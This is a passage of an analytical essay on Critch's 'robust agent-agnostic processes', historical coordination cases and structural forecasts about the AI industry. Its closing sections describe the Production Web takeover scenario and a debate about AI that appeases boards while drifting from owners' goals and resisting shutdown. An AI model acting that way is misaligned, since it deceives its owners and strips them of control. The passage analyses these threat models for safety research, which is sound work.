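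In the model above, Kyoto is the case in which outsiders lose no trade, so a country never gains by joining, however many others have. Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a climate treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance. He doubts that governments could credibly threaten trade restrictions severe enough to do this, and recommends splitting the problem into separate, linked agreements. Governments did something like this in 2016, when they amended the Montreal Protocol to reduce hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs and turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. The International Ozone Commission cites an estimate that the amendment will avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100.

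### Recombinant DNA after Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow the result in bacteria. They were under pressure to carry on, mainly from rival scientists, because the first laboratory to publish gets the credit. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues nevertheless asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. The following February, about 140 researchers met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety precautions. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside them, and the researchers ruled out a few experiments altogether.

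A request from colleagues might not have held for long, but in 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which funded much of this research in the United States, made similar precautions a condition of its grants. James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, soon decided that the alarm was a mistake, but by then his opinion made little difference to what laboratories had to do. The agency kept the rules through several changes of director and relaxed them gradually as the experiments proved safer than people had feared.

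The biologists had several advantages. Few laboratories could do the work, most of the American ones depended on the same funder, and nobody was selling a product yet. A team that waited a few months might lose a discovery but would still exist the next year.

Military rivals behaved differently. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect a month after Asilomar and had no system of inspection. It then secretly expanded its weapons programme, whose scientists used the new techniques to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics, one of the things Berg had asked his colleagues not to do. This fits Dafoe's theory well, because the same restraint held among scientists who read each other's papers but failed between states that couldn't inspect each other's laboratories.

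### Aviation safety

The risk of dying on a commercial flight fell 18-fold, from 1 in 750,000 boardings in 1978–1987 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, according to figures from MIT News. This happened even though airlines have thin profit margins and compete fiercely, which might lead them to cut corners, and even though competition increased after the United States deregulated fares in 1978. Over those decades every major airline, manufacturer and regulator replaced its leaders several times, and some famous airlines went bankrupt.

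In *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020), Will Hunt looked for a race to the bottom in how the aviation industry adopts AI and found a slow race to the top instead. Gupta (2020) gives several reasons in *Research summary*. A crash frightens passengers away from every airline, so the industry discourages companies from competing on safety. When an Airbus advertisement implied that its planes were safer than Boeing's, airlines objected so strongly that Airbus withdrew it. Manufacturers also need certification before they can sell a plane, so they have much less to gain by rushing. Hunt found that companies were using AI first for tasks such as predicting when parts need maintenance, and only cautiously for flying.

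European regulators have since followed a similar order. *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (2024) describes their guidance, which covers AI that assists people first, then AI that works in a team with them, and advanced automation later.

Hunt's preliminary finding that military aviation was even more conservative is harder to reconcile with Dafoe's theory. But the finding dates from 2020, and both sides in the war in Ukraine have since put AI guidance on drones. A military that is cautious in peacetime may become less so once an enemy gains an advantage by abandoning caution.

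Even commercial aviation had a serious failure. Boeing rushed to develop the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus, and US regulators let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Boeing dismissed its chief executive, but in January 2024 a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts. Competitive pressure had led to failure where independent oversight was weakest, and replacing the chief executive did not fix all the underlying problems.

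### Payoffs, rules and verification

One way to redirect a process is to make the harmful choice less profitable. A tax on CFCs did this in the United States, and tradable permits let companies that could cut CFCs cheaply sell their allowances to those that could not, as Resources' *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* describes. Liability also does this, by making a company pay for harm after it happens, but it works poorly for very large disasters because a company can't lose more than it is worth. A company worth $100 billion has no more financial reason to avoid a $1 trillion disaster than a $100 billion one.

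Rules work by changing everyone's options at once, as when Critch's whole group of walkers agrees to eat elsewhere. An airline that paid for better safety equipment alone might have to raise its fares, but if every airline must install it, none of them loses passengers to the others. Rules can also change the incentives of the people who enforce them. Korzekwa notes that regulators get the blame when they approve something harmful but little credit when they approve something good, so whoever holds the job tends to be cautious. This caution can do great harm. He thinks deliberately infecting volunteers to test covid vaccines could have made them available more than a month sooner and saved many thousands of lives.

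Both methods depend on what outsiders can check. Inspectors can recognise a nuclear power plant early in its construction, but Korzekwa points out that a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine. The independent audits in the 2026 White House accord are an attempt at this kind of checking.

The share of projects that a rule stops is a less useful measure of its success for AI than it was for older technologies. Two nuclear plants produce roughly twice as much waste as one, so a rule that stops nine plants out of ten prevents most of the waste. If a single AI system could cause a catastrophe, stopping nine developers out of ten might not be nearly enough.

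### Building a beneficial process

Governments could try to direct competition toward safety instead of weakening it. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposes that governments set the results they want, such as a low accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The paper applies the idea to commercial drones whose AI an attacker could fool.

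Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments choose the goals and leave the methods to specialists. They argue that legislatures can't turn their aims into technical requirements quickly enough, but that if industry sets the standards, private companies end up making decisions that belong to the public.

The weakness is that developers would usually choose and pay their own regulator, as AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues. Suppose a private regulator can earn an extra $10 million a year by being lenient, and losing its licence would cost it $50 million. It has a financial reason to be strict only if the government has more than a 20% chance each year of catching it. The market therefore still needs a competent public regulator, though perhaps a smaller one, to keep the control loop from selecting the most lenient private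 regulators.

The AI Frontiers proposal would require developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own money when they judge a company to be safe. This gives better incentives to prevent moderate accidents, but an insurer can't lose more than it owns either. Lawmakers are trying versions of the licensing model. Connecticut passed a law in 2026 for a pilot with up to five private verifiers, and a bill in Congress would require the largest developers to hire such verifiers. A California bill that would have shielded certified developers from lawsuits failed.

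High-reliability organisations build safeguards into daily work. The social scientists Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied aircraft carriers in the 1980s, where even the most junior sailor could stop a landing if he saw something wrong on the deck. Officers praised people who reported their own mistakes. New crew members learned these habits through constant training. The sailor's authority resembles that of the coder responsible for safety in the AI-team experiments.

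Navies can follow these routines because a carrier doesn't lose customers when it delays a landing. An AI company that copied them would still lose business from the delays. Routines are also limited in what they can do in what the sociologist Charles Perrow called tightly coupled systems, whose parts depend so closely on one another that one failure quickly causes others. Critch suggests in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* that building such systems is itself a RAAP, because engineers often fix the problems of tight coupling by adding more of it.

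### Antitrust law

AI companies could in principle agree among themselves to slow down, but American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A joint promise to delay new models could look much like an agreement to restrict output, and good intentions are not a reliable defence. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, a society of engineers that forbade its members to compete on price argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety and said that such arguments should be made to Congress.

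Antitrust regulators have good reasons to be suspicious when competitors agree to go slowly. In 1969 the US government accused the big car manufacturers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and the companies settled by promising not to do so. An agreement to go slowly can protect the public or protect the companies from having to improve, and outsiders may find it hard to tell which.

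Companies can still share some safety research, adopt the same precautions independently, and lobby together for a law that binds all of them. Lobbying is probably the most useful of these for slowing a race, because a law also covers companies that would have refused to join a voluntary agreement. Under the Montreal Protocol, for example, governments agreed to end CFC production, so chemical companies didn't have to agree among themselves to stop.

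### When one person can be decisive

A founder can choose an organization's rules before it has investors or staff with an interest in keeping existing ones. For example, OpenAI's start as a nonprofit still limited its restructuring ten years later.

Standards are also easiest to influence when a field is small. Berg's letter needed only eleven signatures. But one person can end restraint just as effectively. Climate scientists avoided research on cooling the planet artificially for years, until Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric scientist, published a paper on it in 2006. Korzekwa reports that the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold within two years.

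The number of parties who have to agree matters as well. Suppose that an agreement needs everyone's consent and each party has an independent 80% chance of giving it. With *n* parties, persuading one who would otherwise have refused saves the agreement only if all the others consent, which has a probability of

0.8ⁿ⁻¹

This is 64% with three parties and about 1.4% with twenty. The head of one of three leading AI companies could therefore have a lot of influence over an agreement, but much less if seventeen more companies caught up. The treaty on CFCs partly avoided this problem because it could take effect before every country had joined.

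This kind of influence is compatible with the idea of a RAAP. The substitution test keeps the structure fixed, so it can't detect what someone achieves by changing it. A chief executive who runs her company more carefully than a rival would might make almost no difference, but she might make a large one by persuading a government to require the same care from everyone. If she succeeds, her successors will matter less. For example, American companies stopped making CFCs for nearly all uses by the beginning of 1996, and this didn't require any president after Reagan to care about the ozone layer.

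## What can the concept forecast about the AI industry?

Anyone who read the Montreal Protocol after governments tightened it in 1992 could have predicted that American companies would stop making CFCs within a few years, without knowing who would be running those companies. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch hopes for similar predictions about AI but gives no method for making them. The tests described so far suggest one:

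1. Name an outcome and a date, in terms that an outsider can check.
2. Find the control loop that would push the industry back if it drifted away from that outcome.
3. List the roles in the loop and everyone who could fill them.
4. Estimate how strong the pressure is and how fast it acts.
5. List what could break the loop before the date.
6. Give a probability, and say what result would count against the forecast.

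The third step follows Gilbert's suggestion to look at roles before particular firms. It also helps identify forecasts that only seem agent-agnostic. Many companies could be AI developers and several could be their cloud providers, but TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. A forecast that assumes a steady supply of chips therefore depends heavily on one company.

### Counting survivors is easier than naming them

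Suppose eight companies train frontier models, and each independently has a 75% chance of still doing so in three years. A forecast that five to seven will remain has a 79% chance of being right, while one that names the six survivors and the two dropouts has only about a 1% chance (0.75⁶ × 0.25²). Real companies' outcomes aren't independent, since several might stop at the same time if investors lost interest in AI, so a careful forecaster would use a wider range.

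Dates are difficult to forecast because a small error in estimating the strength of the pressure causes a large error in timing. In the earlier selection example, lowering the fast companies' yearly advantage from 25% to 10% lengthened the process from 10 years to 23, so a forecaster could predict the direction correctly and still miss the date by more than a decade.

It is hardest to predict which company will win when being ahead helps a company get further ahead. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) examines the risk that the market for AI models could tip, with one company attracting so many customers that its competitors can't catch up. If a market is about to tip, we may be able to predict from its structure that one company will win, but not which one, because that could depend on a lucky product launch.

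How an industry raises money is also a good subject for structural forecasts. Someone who knew the cost of computing power in 2019 could have guessed where AI companies would find the money to pay for it without knowing much about their founders.

### How many frontier developers will remain?

The number of frontier developers at the end of 2029 depends on how far behind a company can be and still count. Suppose that a frontier developer's best model must be no more than six months behind the world's best on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and that two developers under common control count as one. A twelve-month limit would include companies with quite modest means, because the research group Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

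Training a model costs the same however many customers it has. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2024), Korinek and Vipra predicted that the market for the most capable models would tend towards concentration because of such economies of scale and because of economies of scope, which arise when one model can do many jobs. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure grew from $433 million in the whole of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

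High costs don't by themselves mean few companies, however. Suppose that customers pay developers $200 billion a year more than it costs to run the models for them, and that keeping up with the frontier costs each developer $40 billion a year. The market can then support at most

200 / 40 = 5

developers. If the market doubles while the cost of keeping up triples, the limit falls to 400 / 120, which leaves room for three. If both double, it stays at five. The number of developers falls only if the cost of keeping up grows faster than what customers will pay for. These figures are invented, and Anthropic's real spending includes the cost of serving customers, so one can't simply put it into the formula. Companies with other large businesses, such as Google, can also stay in the race at a loss.

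Fierce competition is the obvious evidence against concentration. *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*, an online summary of the 2024 paper, notes two findings that seem to conflict with its argument. Developers were cutting prices almost to the cost of running their models, and a company only 17 months old had got close to the top. The new company's rise does count against concentration, but the price cuts could lead to it. A developer that charges barely more than its running costs can't recover what it spent on training, so some developers will eventually run out of money.

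Prices have continued to fall. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) had put the fall at 5- to 10-fold. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, the economist Nils Lehr asked how much of the fall came from companies selling at a loss. If much of it did, prices could rise again when investors want their money back.

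Cheaper AI does not necessarily favour small companies, because these estimates cover the cost of using a model, and the barrier to new developers is the cost of training one. The timing of the fall may even favour companies that can afford to train constantly. Roodman and Bye find that costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a new level, by 66% a quarter. At that rate, a task that costs $1 when the best model first manages it costs about 12 cents six months later. They suggest that the leader can charge a premium only briefly before competition and better technology remove it. A developer that wants to keep earning a premium has to train another model. This is the control loop behind the forecast, and it works much the same whoever runs the developer.

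Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, adds that frontier companies also benefit from falling costs, so open models threaten them less than it seems. Revenue figures support this. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that China's six leading AI firms, several of which release open models, earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

Chinese developers also have much less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. But a country that doesn't trust foreign AI has a reason to keep its own developer, even an unprofitable one. China and the United States would probably each keep at least one developer even if a single world market would support only two or three in total.

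The amounts that large technology companies have promised to spend could push the number either way. In October 2026, Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion in future commitments by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, made up of $1.3 trillion in leases and $1.9 trillion in other purchases. Some of this is not for data centres, and the companies report their commitments differently. The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI* gives the July total for the same companies without Oracle. It is safer to compare one company's figures over time. Alphabet's commitments rose from about $900 billion to more than $1 trillion in those three months.

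Many of these contracts will outlast the people who signed them. Nearly half of Meta's $800 billion is for data centre leases that haven't begun, some for 30 years, so whoever runs Meta in 2040 will still be paying for decisions made in 2026. But the data centres may not benefit the companies that ordered them. If the industry builds more computing power than it can use, the owners will rent it out cheaply, and a newcomer could train a large model for much less than today.

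A reasonable structural forecast is that three to six separately controlled developers will meet the six-month standard at the end of 2029, at least one of them Chinese. This has perhaps a 65% chance of being right. The strongest pressure against it is the speed at which followers learn to copy the leaders. Either eight qualifying developers or only one would count against the forecast. A qualifying company that had spent less than a tenth as much on computing as the largest developer would most damage the argument about costs, even if the total number were between three and six.

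### Will developers merge with their suppliers?

Economic Policy's *AI monopolies* summarises another of Korinek and Vipra's 2024 predictions, that AI developers would have growing incentives to combine with the companies that supply their chips and data. By late 2026 the developers had become very closely tied to those companies, though mostly through contracts and minority stakes.

In a loop that The Decoder described in February 2026, cloud companies invest in AI developers, who spend the money on cloud services, and the resulting orders help to justify the next round of construction. Amazon, for example, has invested in Anthropic, which has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over ten years, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon also recorded a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on its stake in the first quarter of 2026.

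The suppliers depend on the developers too. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic account for more than $1 trillion of the major cloud companies' roughly $2 trillion in unfilled orders. The cloud companies therefore have a strong incentive to keep a big customer from failing.

A developer that bought its data centres outright would no longer depend on the companies that rent them out, but Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front. At its late-2026 rate, Anthropic's entire spending on computing would buy about one a year, with no money left to run its models in the meantime.

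Suppliers have therefore begun to act as lenders. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes how notes from the chip company Broadcom cover Anthropic's rent for chips. The 9% interest is added to the debt instead of being payable in cash. If it compounds annually and Anthropic repays nothing, the debt will double in about eight years. Google can also make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. A developer may lose such funding when it needs it most, because a company that misses its targets is usually already short of cash.

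Developers resist this dependence as Pfeffer and Salancik would expect. Anthropic has spread its computing over Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. Selling shares to the public gives developers another source of money, and three American companies might list at more than $1 trillion in 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, published that June. Few suppliers could afford to buy a company at that price. SpaceX did combine a developer with its data centres by taking over xAI, but Elon Musk controlled both, so that merger may owe more to him than to the structure of the industry.

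Through the end of 2029, OpenAI and Anthropic will probably get most of their computing power from other companies without coming under those companies' control. This forecast would be wrong if either ran most of its work on hardware it owned, or if a supplier took it over.

### A worked probability

The concept can help forecast whether one cloud or chip company will take over OpenAI or Anthropic by 31 December 2029, either by controlling most of the votes or by hiring most of the staff, as Microsoft did with Inflection. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom could each be the buyer, so the forecast doesn't depend much on what any one of them wants.

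The event most likely to change the answer is a funding crisis, defined here as one of the two developers missing or renegotiating payments worth at least $10 billion. Kahn (2026) observes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has to pay for its computing whether or not its customers stay, and they can leave at any time. Investors have had doubts about suppliers as well. According to The Decoder, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft lost a combined $950 billion in market value after they reported their results in early 2026. However, Epoch AI concluded from an August study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing power. Suppose the chance of a crisis by the end of 2029 is 30%.

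Without a crisis, a takeover is improbable, perhaps 4%, because Anthropic's founders and OpenAI's Foundation could refuse it. In a crisis, they might have little choice, and a supplier would be a natural rescuer because it would otherwise lose a large part of its orders. But new investors might step in, or the developer might simply shrink, so the chance is perhaps 35%. The overall probability is

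0.30 × 0.35 + 0.70 × 0.04 = 0.133

or about 13%. All of the inputs are judgements, and someone who disagrees can replace them. With a 50% chance of a crisis, for example, the result is about 20%.

The estimate should also change as news arrives. Suppose that revenue at one of the two companies falls for two quarters in a row. If this would happen in 70% of the cases that end in a crisis but only 15% of the others, the chance of a crisis rises to

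(0.30 × 0.70) / (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.15) ≈ 0.67

and the chance of a takeover to 25%. Regulators could move it in the other direction. If a promise to block any such deal cut the chance of a takeover to 15% in a crisis and 1% otherwise, the total would fall to about 5%.

| News | Chance of a crisis | Chance of a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13% |
| Revenue falls for two quarters | 67% | 25% |
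| A crisis occurs | 100% | 35% |
| Regulators promise to block takeovers | 30% | 5% |

Replacing Sam Altman or Dario Amodei would change these numbers less than a crisis would. A founder who badly wanted to sell could still raise the 4% estimate considerably, so even this forecast isn't fully agent-agnostic.

### Will governments take a larger part?

A government can buy from an AI developer, own it, or decide what it may sell and to whom. As models become more capable, they become more useful to armies and more dangerous in the wrong hands. This gives officials more reason to intervene, and each intervention by one government gives its rivals a reason to do the same.

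Export controls are the clearest sign that this loop works under different leaders. Joe Biden's administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Donald Trump's administration reversed much of Biden's AI policy but kept many of the controls. However, in 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell some weaker chips in China in return for a share of the revenue.

Government purchases have mattered much less to the developers' finances. In 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic took in 84 times that amount in the third quarter of 2026. A developer could afford to lose a customer like the Defense Department, but it couldn't ignore an order to stop selling its models. In *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, Roytburg (June 2026) told prospective investors that the government could shut the company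 down.

Ownership is harder to predict. The American government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, which few people would have expected from a Republican administration. State investment funds from the Gulf have also bought small stakes in leading AI developers. A forecast that states will own part of the industry has therefore already come true, and such a forecast is useful only if it specifies a minimum stake.

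The main opposing pressure is competition between governments for investment. In one version of Critch's Production Web, countries with loose rules attract the automated companies and grow rich, while stricter countries relax theirs or fall behind. Trump's promise never to "stifle the growth" of AI fits this scenario. Local politics may not fit it as well. Morningstar's interviewer noted growing opposition to data centres around the United States and expected it to become a big election issue.

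There seems to be about a 70% chance that by the end of 2028 the US federal government will have imposed at least one new binding duty on frontier developers, such as mandatory testing, but will own less than a tenth of each of them. Voluntary agreements like the 2026 White House accord don't count as binding. If models become much more capable and the government still imposes nothing, the loop is weaker than this argument assumes. This is the least agent-agnostic of the three forecasts, because one president can reverse a predecessor's policy by signing an order.

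### How earlier forecasts did

Forecasts with probabilities are easy to score. A common measure, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Most of the well-known structural forecasts about AI gave no probabilities, and many gave no date by which to judge them.

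Korinek and Vipra's forecast of concentration has been partly right. Most of the revenue goes to a few companies, but capable models have spread more widely. They also made the forecast more cautious as they revised their work. The April 2024 draft said that the market "will have a tendency towards concentration", but by November they wrote only that economic forces "may create" one. Their forecast about suppliers has been more accurate, though they predicted growing incentives to combine, which is a safer claim than predicting mergers.

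In the discussion under his 2021 post, Critch wrote that he suspected people working on existential risk would neglect "multi/multi delegation" for at least the next three to five years. In multi/multi delegation, many people or organisations hand decisions to many AI systems. He suspected this partly because Christiano doubted the value of the technical work Critch wanted done.

Critch's forecast that the subject would stay neglected was probably right. The Cooperative AI Foundation began funding related research in 2021, but most technical safety work still dealt with one model at a time. *Worse Together*, in which each person had an agent of their own, is a good example of the research Critch had in mind, and it appeared in late 2026, after his five years were up. But he never defined "neglect", and because he wrote "at least", the forecast could have failed only if many researchers had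 taken up the subject before the spring of 2024.

In June 2026, Epoch AI made the much more precise forecast that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their combined cash from operations in the third quarter. By October, capital spending had overtaken cash from operations at Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. This fits the forecast but doesn't confirm it, because a large surplus at Microsoft could outweigh the others' deficits. Even if the forecast was right, it wouldn't be strong evidence for structural forecasting, since anyone could have extended the trend by one quarter.

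Two documents from the spring of 2023 contained bolder predictions. In a pitch to investors, Anthropic argued that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards. A few weeks later, a Google engineer argued in a leaked memo that neither Google nor OpenAI had any lasting advantage and that open-source developers would outcompete both. It is too early to judge Anthropic's prediction, because the period in which rivals might catch up has barely begun. Open models did improve quickly, as the engineer expected, but so far they have not outcompeted OpenAI.

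This sample is small, and it is biased because people remember striking forecasts longer than dull ones. It still suggests that forecasters have been better at identifying pressures than at predicting how large their effects would be.

### When both sides sound inevitable

An investor who read the Anthropic pitch in 2023 could have become certain that a few companies would dominate AI. A month later, the Google memo would have made the opposite seem just as certain. Both documents described real pressures, but neither estimated how strong the pressure it described was relative to the one in the other document.

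One way to test a forecast is to write the best case for the opposite forecast and see whether it relies on the same facts. Price cuts, for example, might mean that leaders are driving out weaker rivals or that rivals are catching up. The rivals' share of revenue is more informative, because it should shrink in the first case and grow in the second. It also helps to ask which market the forecast covers. Gans's *Is market power in AI inevitable?* distinguishes the markets for training data, for the data users feed into a model, and for the model's predictions. A company might dominate one of these markets and face plenty of competition in another.

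Believing that an outcome is inevitable can also help cause it. Suppose each company in the earlier assurance game thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival will slow down, which is enough for both to do so. Then a respected forecaster announces that nobody can stop the race, and both companies lower their estimate to 40%, which is too low for either to slow down. They both keep racing, and the forecast comes true even though the chips, the money and the customers are the same as before. Investors can have a similar effect if they fund only the companies they expect to survive.

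Forecasts can be self-defeating as well as self-fulfilling. For example, a prediction of monopoly can persuade a regulator to prevent one. Forecasters can reduce both effects by publishing the probability of an outcome under different choices. "There is an 80% chance of a race if no binding limit exists by 2028, and 30% if one does" is less quotable than "the race is unstoppable", but it gives a chief executive or a senator a reason to pursue the limit.

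## Does the process end with humans losing control?

Competition could lead companies to automate most of the economy, whoever runs them, and still leave people in charge of it. Owners could still give orders to automated companies, and governments could still tax and regulate them. Critch expects automation to lead to people losing control, and his critics mostly dispute that step.

### The Production Web

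The first version of the story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* begins with several technology companies selling software that helps managers make decisions. The software turns out to be able to do the managers' jobs, sometimes even the chief executive's, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies negotiate fastest, so they increasingly trade with one another. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities, and factories whose robots can build almost anything, form a network that needs nothing from outside. One of these firms then automates engineering too. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced the workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

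For a while people do very well, because goods are extremely cheap. But each company's real aims are contained in a huge set of numbers. Training tuned these numbers for profitable business practices, and nobody can interpret them. Human-run banks are too slow, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. Even the boards can't tell whether their companies are serving people or "merely appeasing" them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut down their well-defended facilities. The companies gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

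In Critch's second version, software replaces the engineers first and the managers later. In the third, some banks automate themselves to keep the companies' business, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies are doing but also compete to attract them. Some people ask for a shutdown, but to carry it out, governments would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

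The last version takes little more than a year. A company gives away bargaining software, which developers use to set up digital organisations that trade on their own account. By day 150, these organisations have deals with almost every major company. They give people houses, cars and yachts, partly to discourage opposition, and persuade the nuclear powers to disarm, sending armed drones to some of the leaders. Then they start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories.

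Critch's other story is the Flash War, in which two countries' threats of retaliation turn a false alarm into a war that kills everyone.

### What four versions can show

Critch changes the actors in each version of the Production Web but keeps the same outcome, to direct attention to the competitive pressure present in every version. The variants are also a reason not to rely on a remedy that blocks only one route to that outcome.

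Critch's stories aren't evidence that the ending is likely. He wrote all of the endings, so their agreement doesn't support the conclusion the way four experiments with the same result would. He also varied only steps that few people dispute. In every version, companies stop serving their owners and governments fail to stop them. A harder test would be to explain why humanity still dies out when the software reports honestly to shareholders, or when the US and Chinese governments agree on limits.

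Having many routes to an outcome makes it more likely, but no more likely than the steps all the routes share. If every route requires governments to fail to stop the companies, and the chance of that is 10%, then a hundred different ways of automating banks can't raise the probability of the outcome above 10%.

### How events compare so far

The engineering-first version has been the better guide to AI companies. When Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, its models wrote a few percent of the company's production code. By May 2026 they wrote more than 80%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's amended listing documents, puts the share of all code contributions in September at over 90%. The head of Claude Code had already said in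 January that the share was "pretty much 100%" (Fortune, 2026), so the number evidently depends on what one counts.

The amount of code grew even faster. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. For the third quarter, Anthropic put the figure at more than 45 times. The amount of code is a poor measure of useful work, though, and the share that AI writes doesn't show that people have stopped writing it. If engineers still wrote as much by hand as in 2024, their code would make up about 2% of a total that had grown 45-fold.

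Management has changed less. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the person made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. But these sessions were interactive, so they show little about work AI does with nobody present.

So far, events fit the early part of the story, in which companies adopt AI because it makes them faster. Nothing like a self-sufficient network of companies exists. AI developers still raise dollars from human investors and need people to build their data centres.

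### Would companies abandon their own shareholders?

In the discussion under Critch's post, Paul Christiano accepted much of the economics, including that companies would automate, trade with one another and invest heavily. But he couldn't see why their owners would die. A company whose AI wanted what the shareholders wanted would automate as quickly as its rivals and then give the shareholders the proceeds. If food or oxygen ran short, it would work hard to secure more. Its automated chief executive would also explain to the board where things were heading.

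None of this happens in the story, so Christiano concluded that the companies' AI had failed at ordinary intent alignment. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, read it the same way. She added that people with aligned AI could ask it to design better ways for AI systems to cooperate.

Critch answered by describing how a board might lose control. At first the directors meet regularly with the automated chief executive and correct its decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board asks for fewer. The AI may warn that its decisions will match the directors' wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead because their rivals have done the same. Every board wishes all the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, partly because antitrust law discourages it.

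He also objected to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. Suppose that each decision preserves 99.99% of the match between what the company does and what its owners want. After a million decisions, almost none of the match is left (0.9999^1,000,000 ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴). But if a board meeting restored the match after every thousand decisions, the match would never fall below about 90%. This is why boards giving up their meetings matters so much in Critch's account. The calculation assumes that small errors add up instead of cancelling out, and that the AI never corrects its own errors.

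Christiano replied that Critch was describing misalignment. In his view, central examples of what alignment research tries to prevent include a system that keeps its owner happy from day to day while drifting away from what the owner really wants, and one that takes the owner's property and won't return it when asked.

They were partly arguing about a word. Another reader raised the more substantive question of how much work a check-in takes. If a small team can do it in a couple of days, the AI was only slightly misaligned, and a rule that made every company hold check-ins could solve much of the problem. If it takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, the AI itself is the problem. The burden also depends on the pace of business, since a two-day pause is short today but would be long if competitors could complete a year's worth of deals in that time.

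### What does it cost to keep human values?

Critch argued that organisations with no aim beyond acquiring more resources tend to outcompete those that also care about something else, such as people having good relationships with their children. Christiano thought this would happen "very, very slowly". In his example, the average person saves 99% of her income and you save 95%. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, your share of it will have fallen by about half.

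He seems to have overestimated the loss. If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the part of your original share that you keep is

10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

so your share falls by about 31%. The economy would have to grow about 28 million-fold before it halved. The correction strengthens Christiano's point, but the result is quite different for people who save much less.

| Your savings rate | Part of your original share that you keep | Growth in your wealth |
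|---|---|---|
| 95% | 69% | 6,900-fold |
| 90% | 43% | 4,300-fold |
| 75% | 11% | 1,100-fold |
| 50% | 1% | 105-fold |

It also matters whether people save out of their income or their wealth. Suppose that everyone else spends 1% of their total wealth each year and you spend 5%. How much of your share you lose then depends on how long the growth takes. If the economy grows 73% a year, it reaches 10,000 times its size in about 17 years and your share halves, as Christiano said. At 3% a year it takes about 312 years, and you keep roughly three millionths of your share. People who spend more of their wealth would therefore lose less of their share in a fast AI boom than in a slow one.

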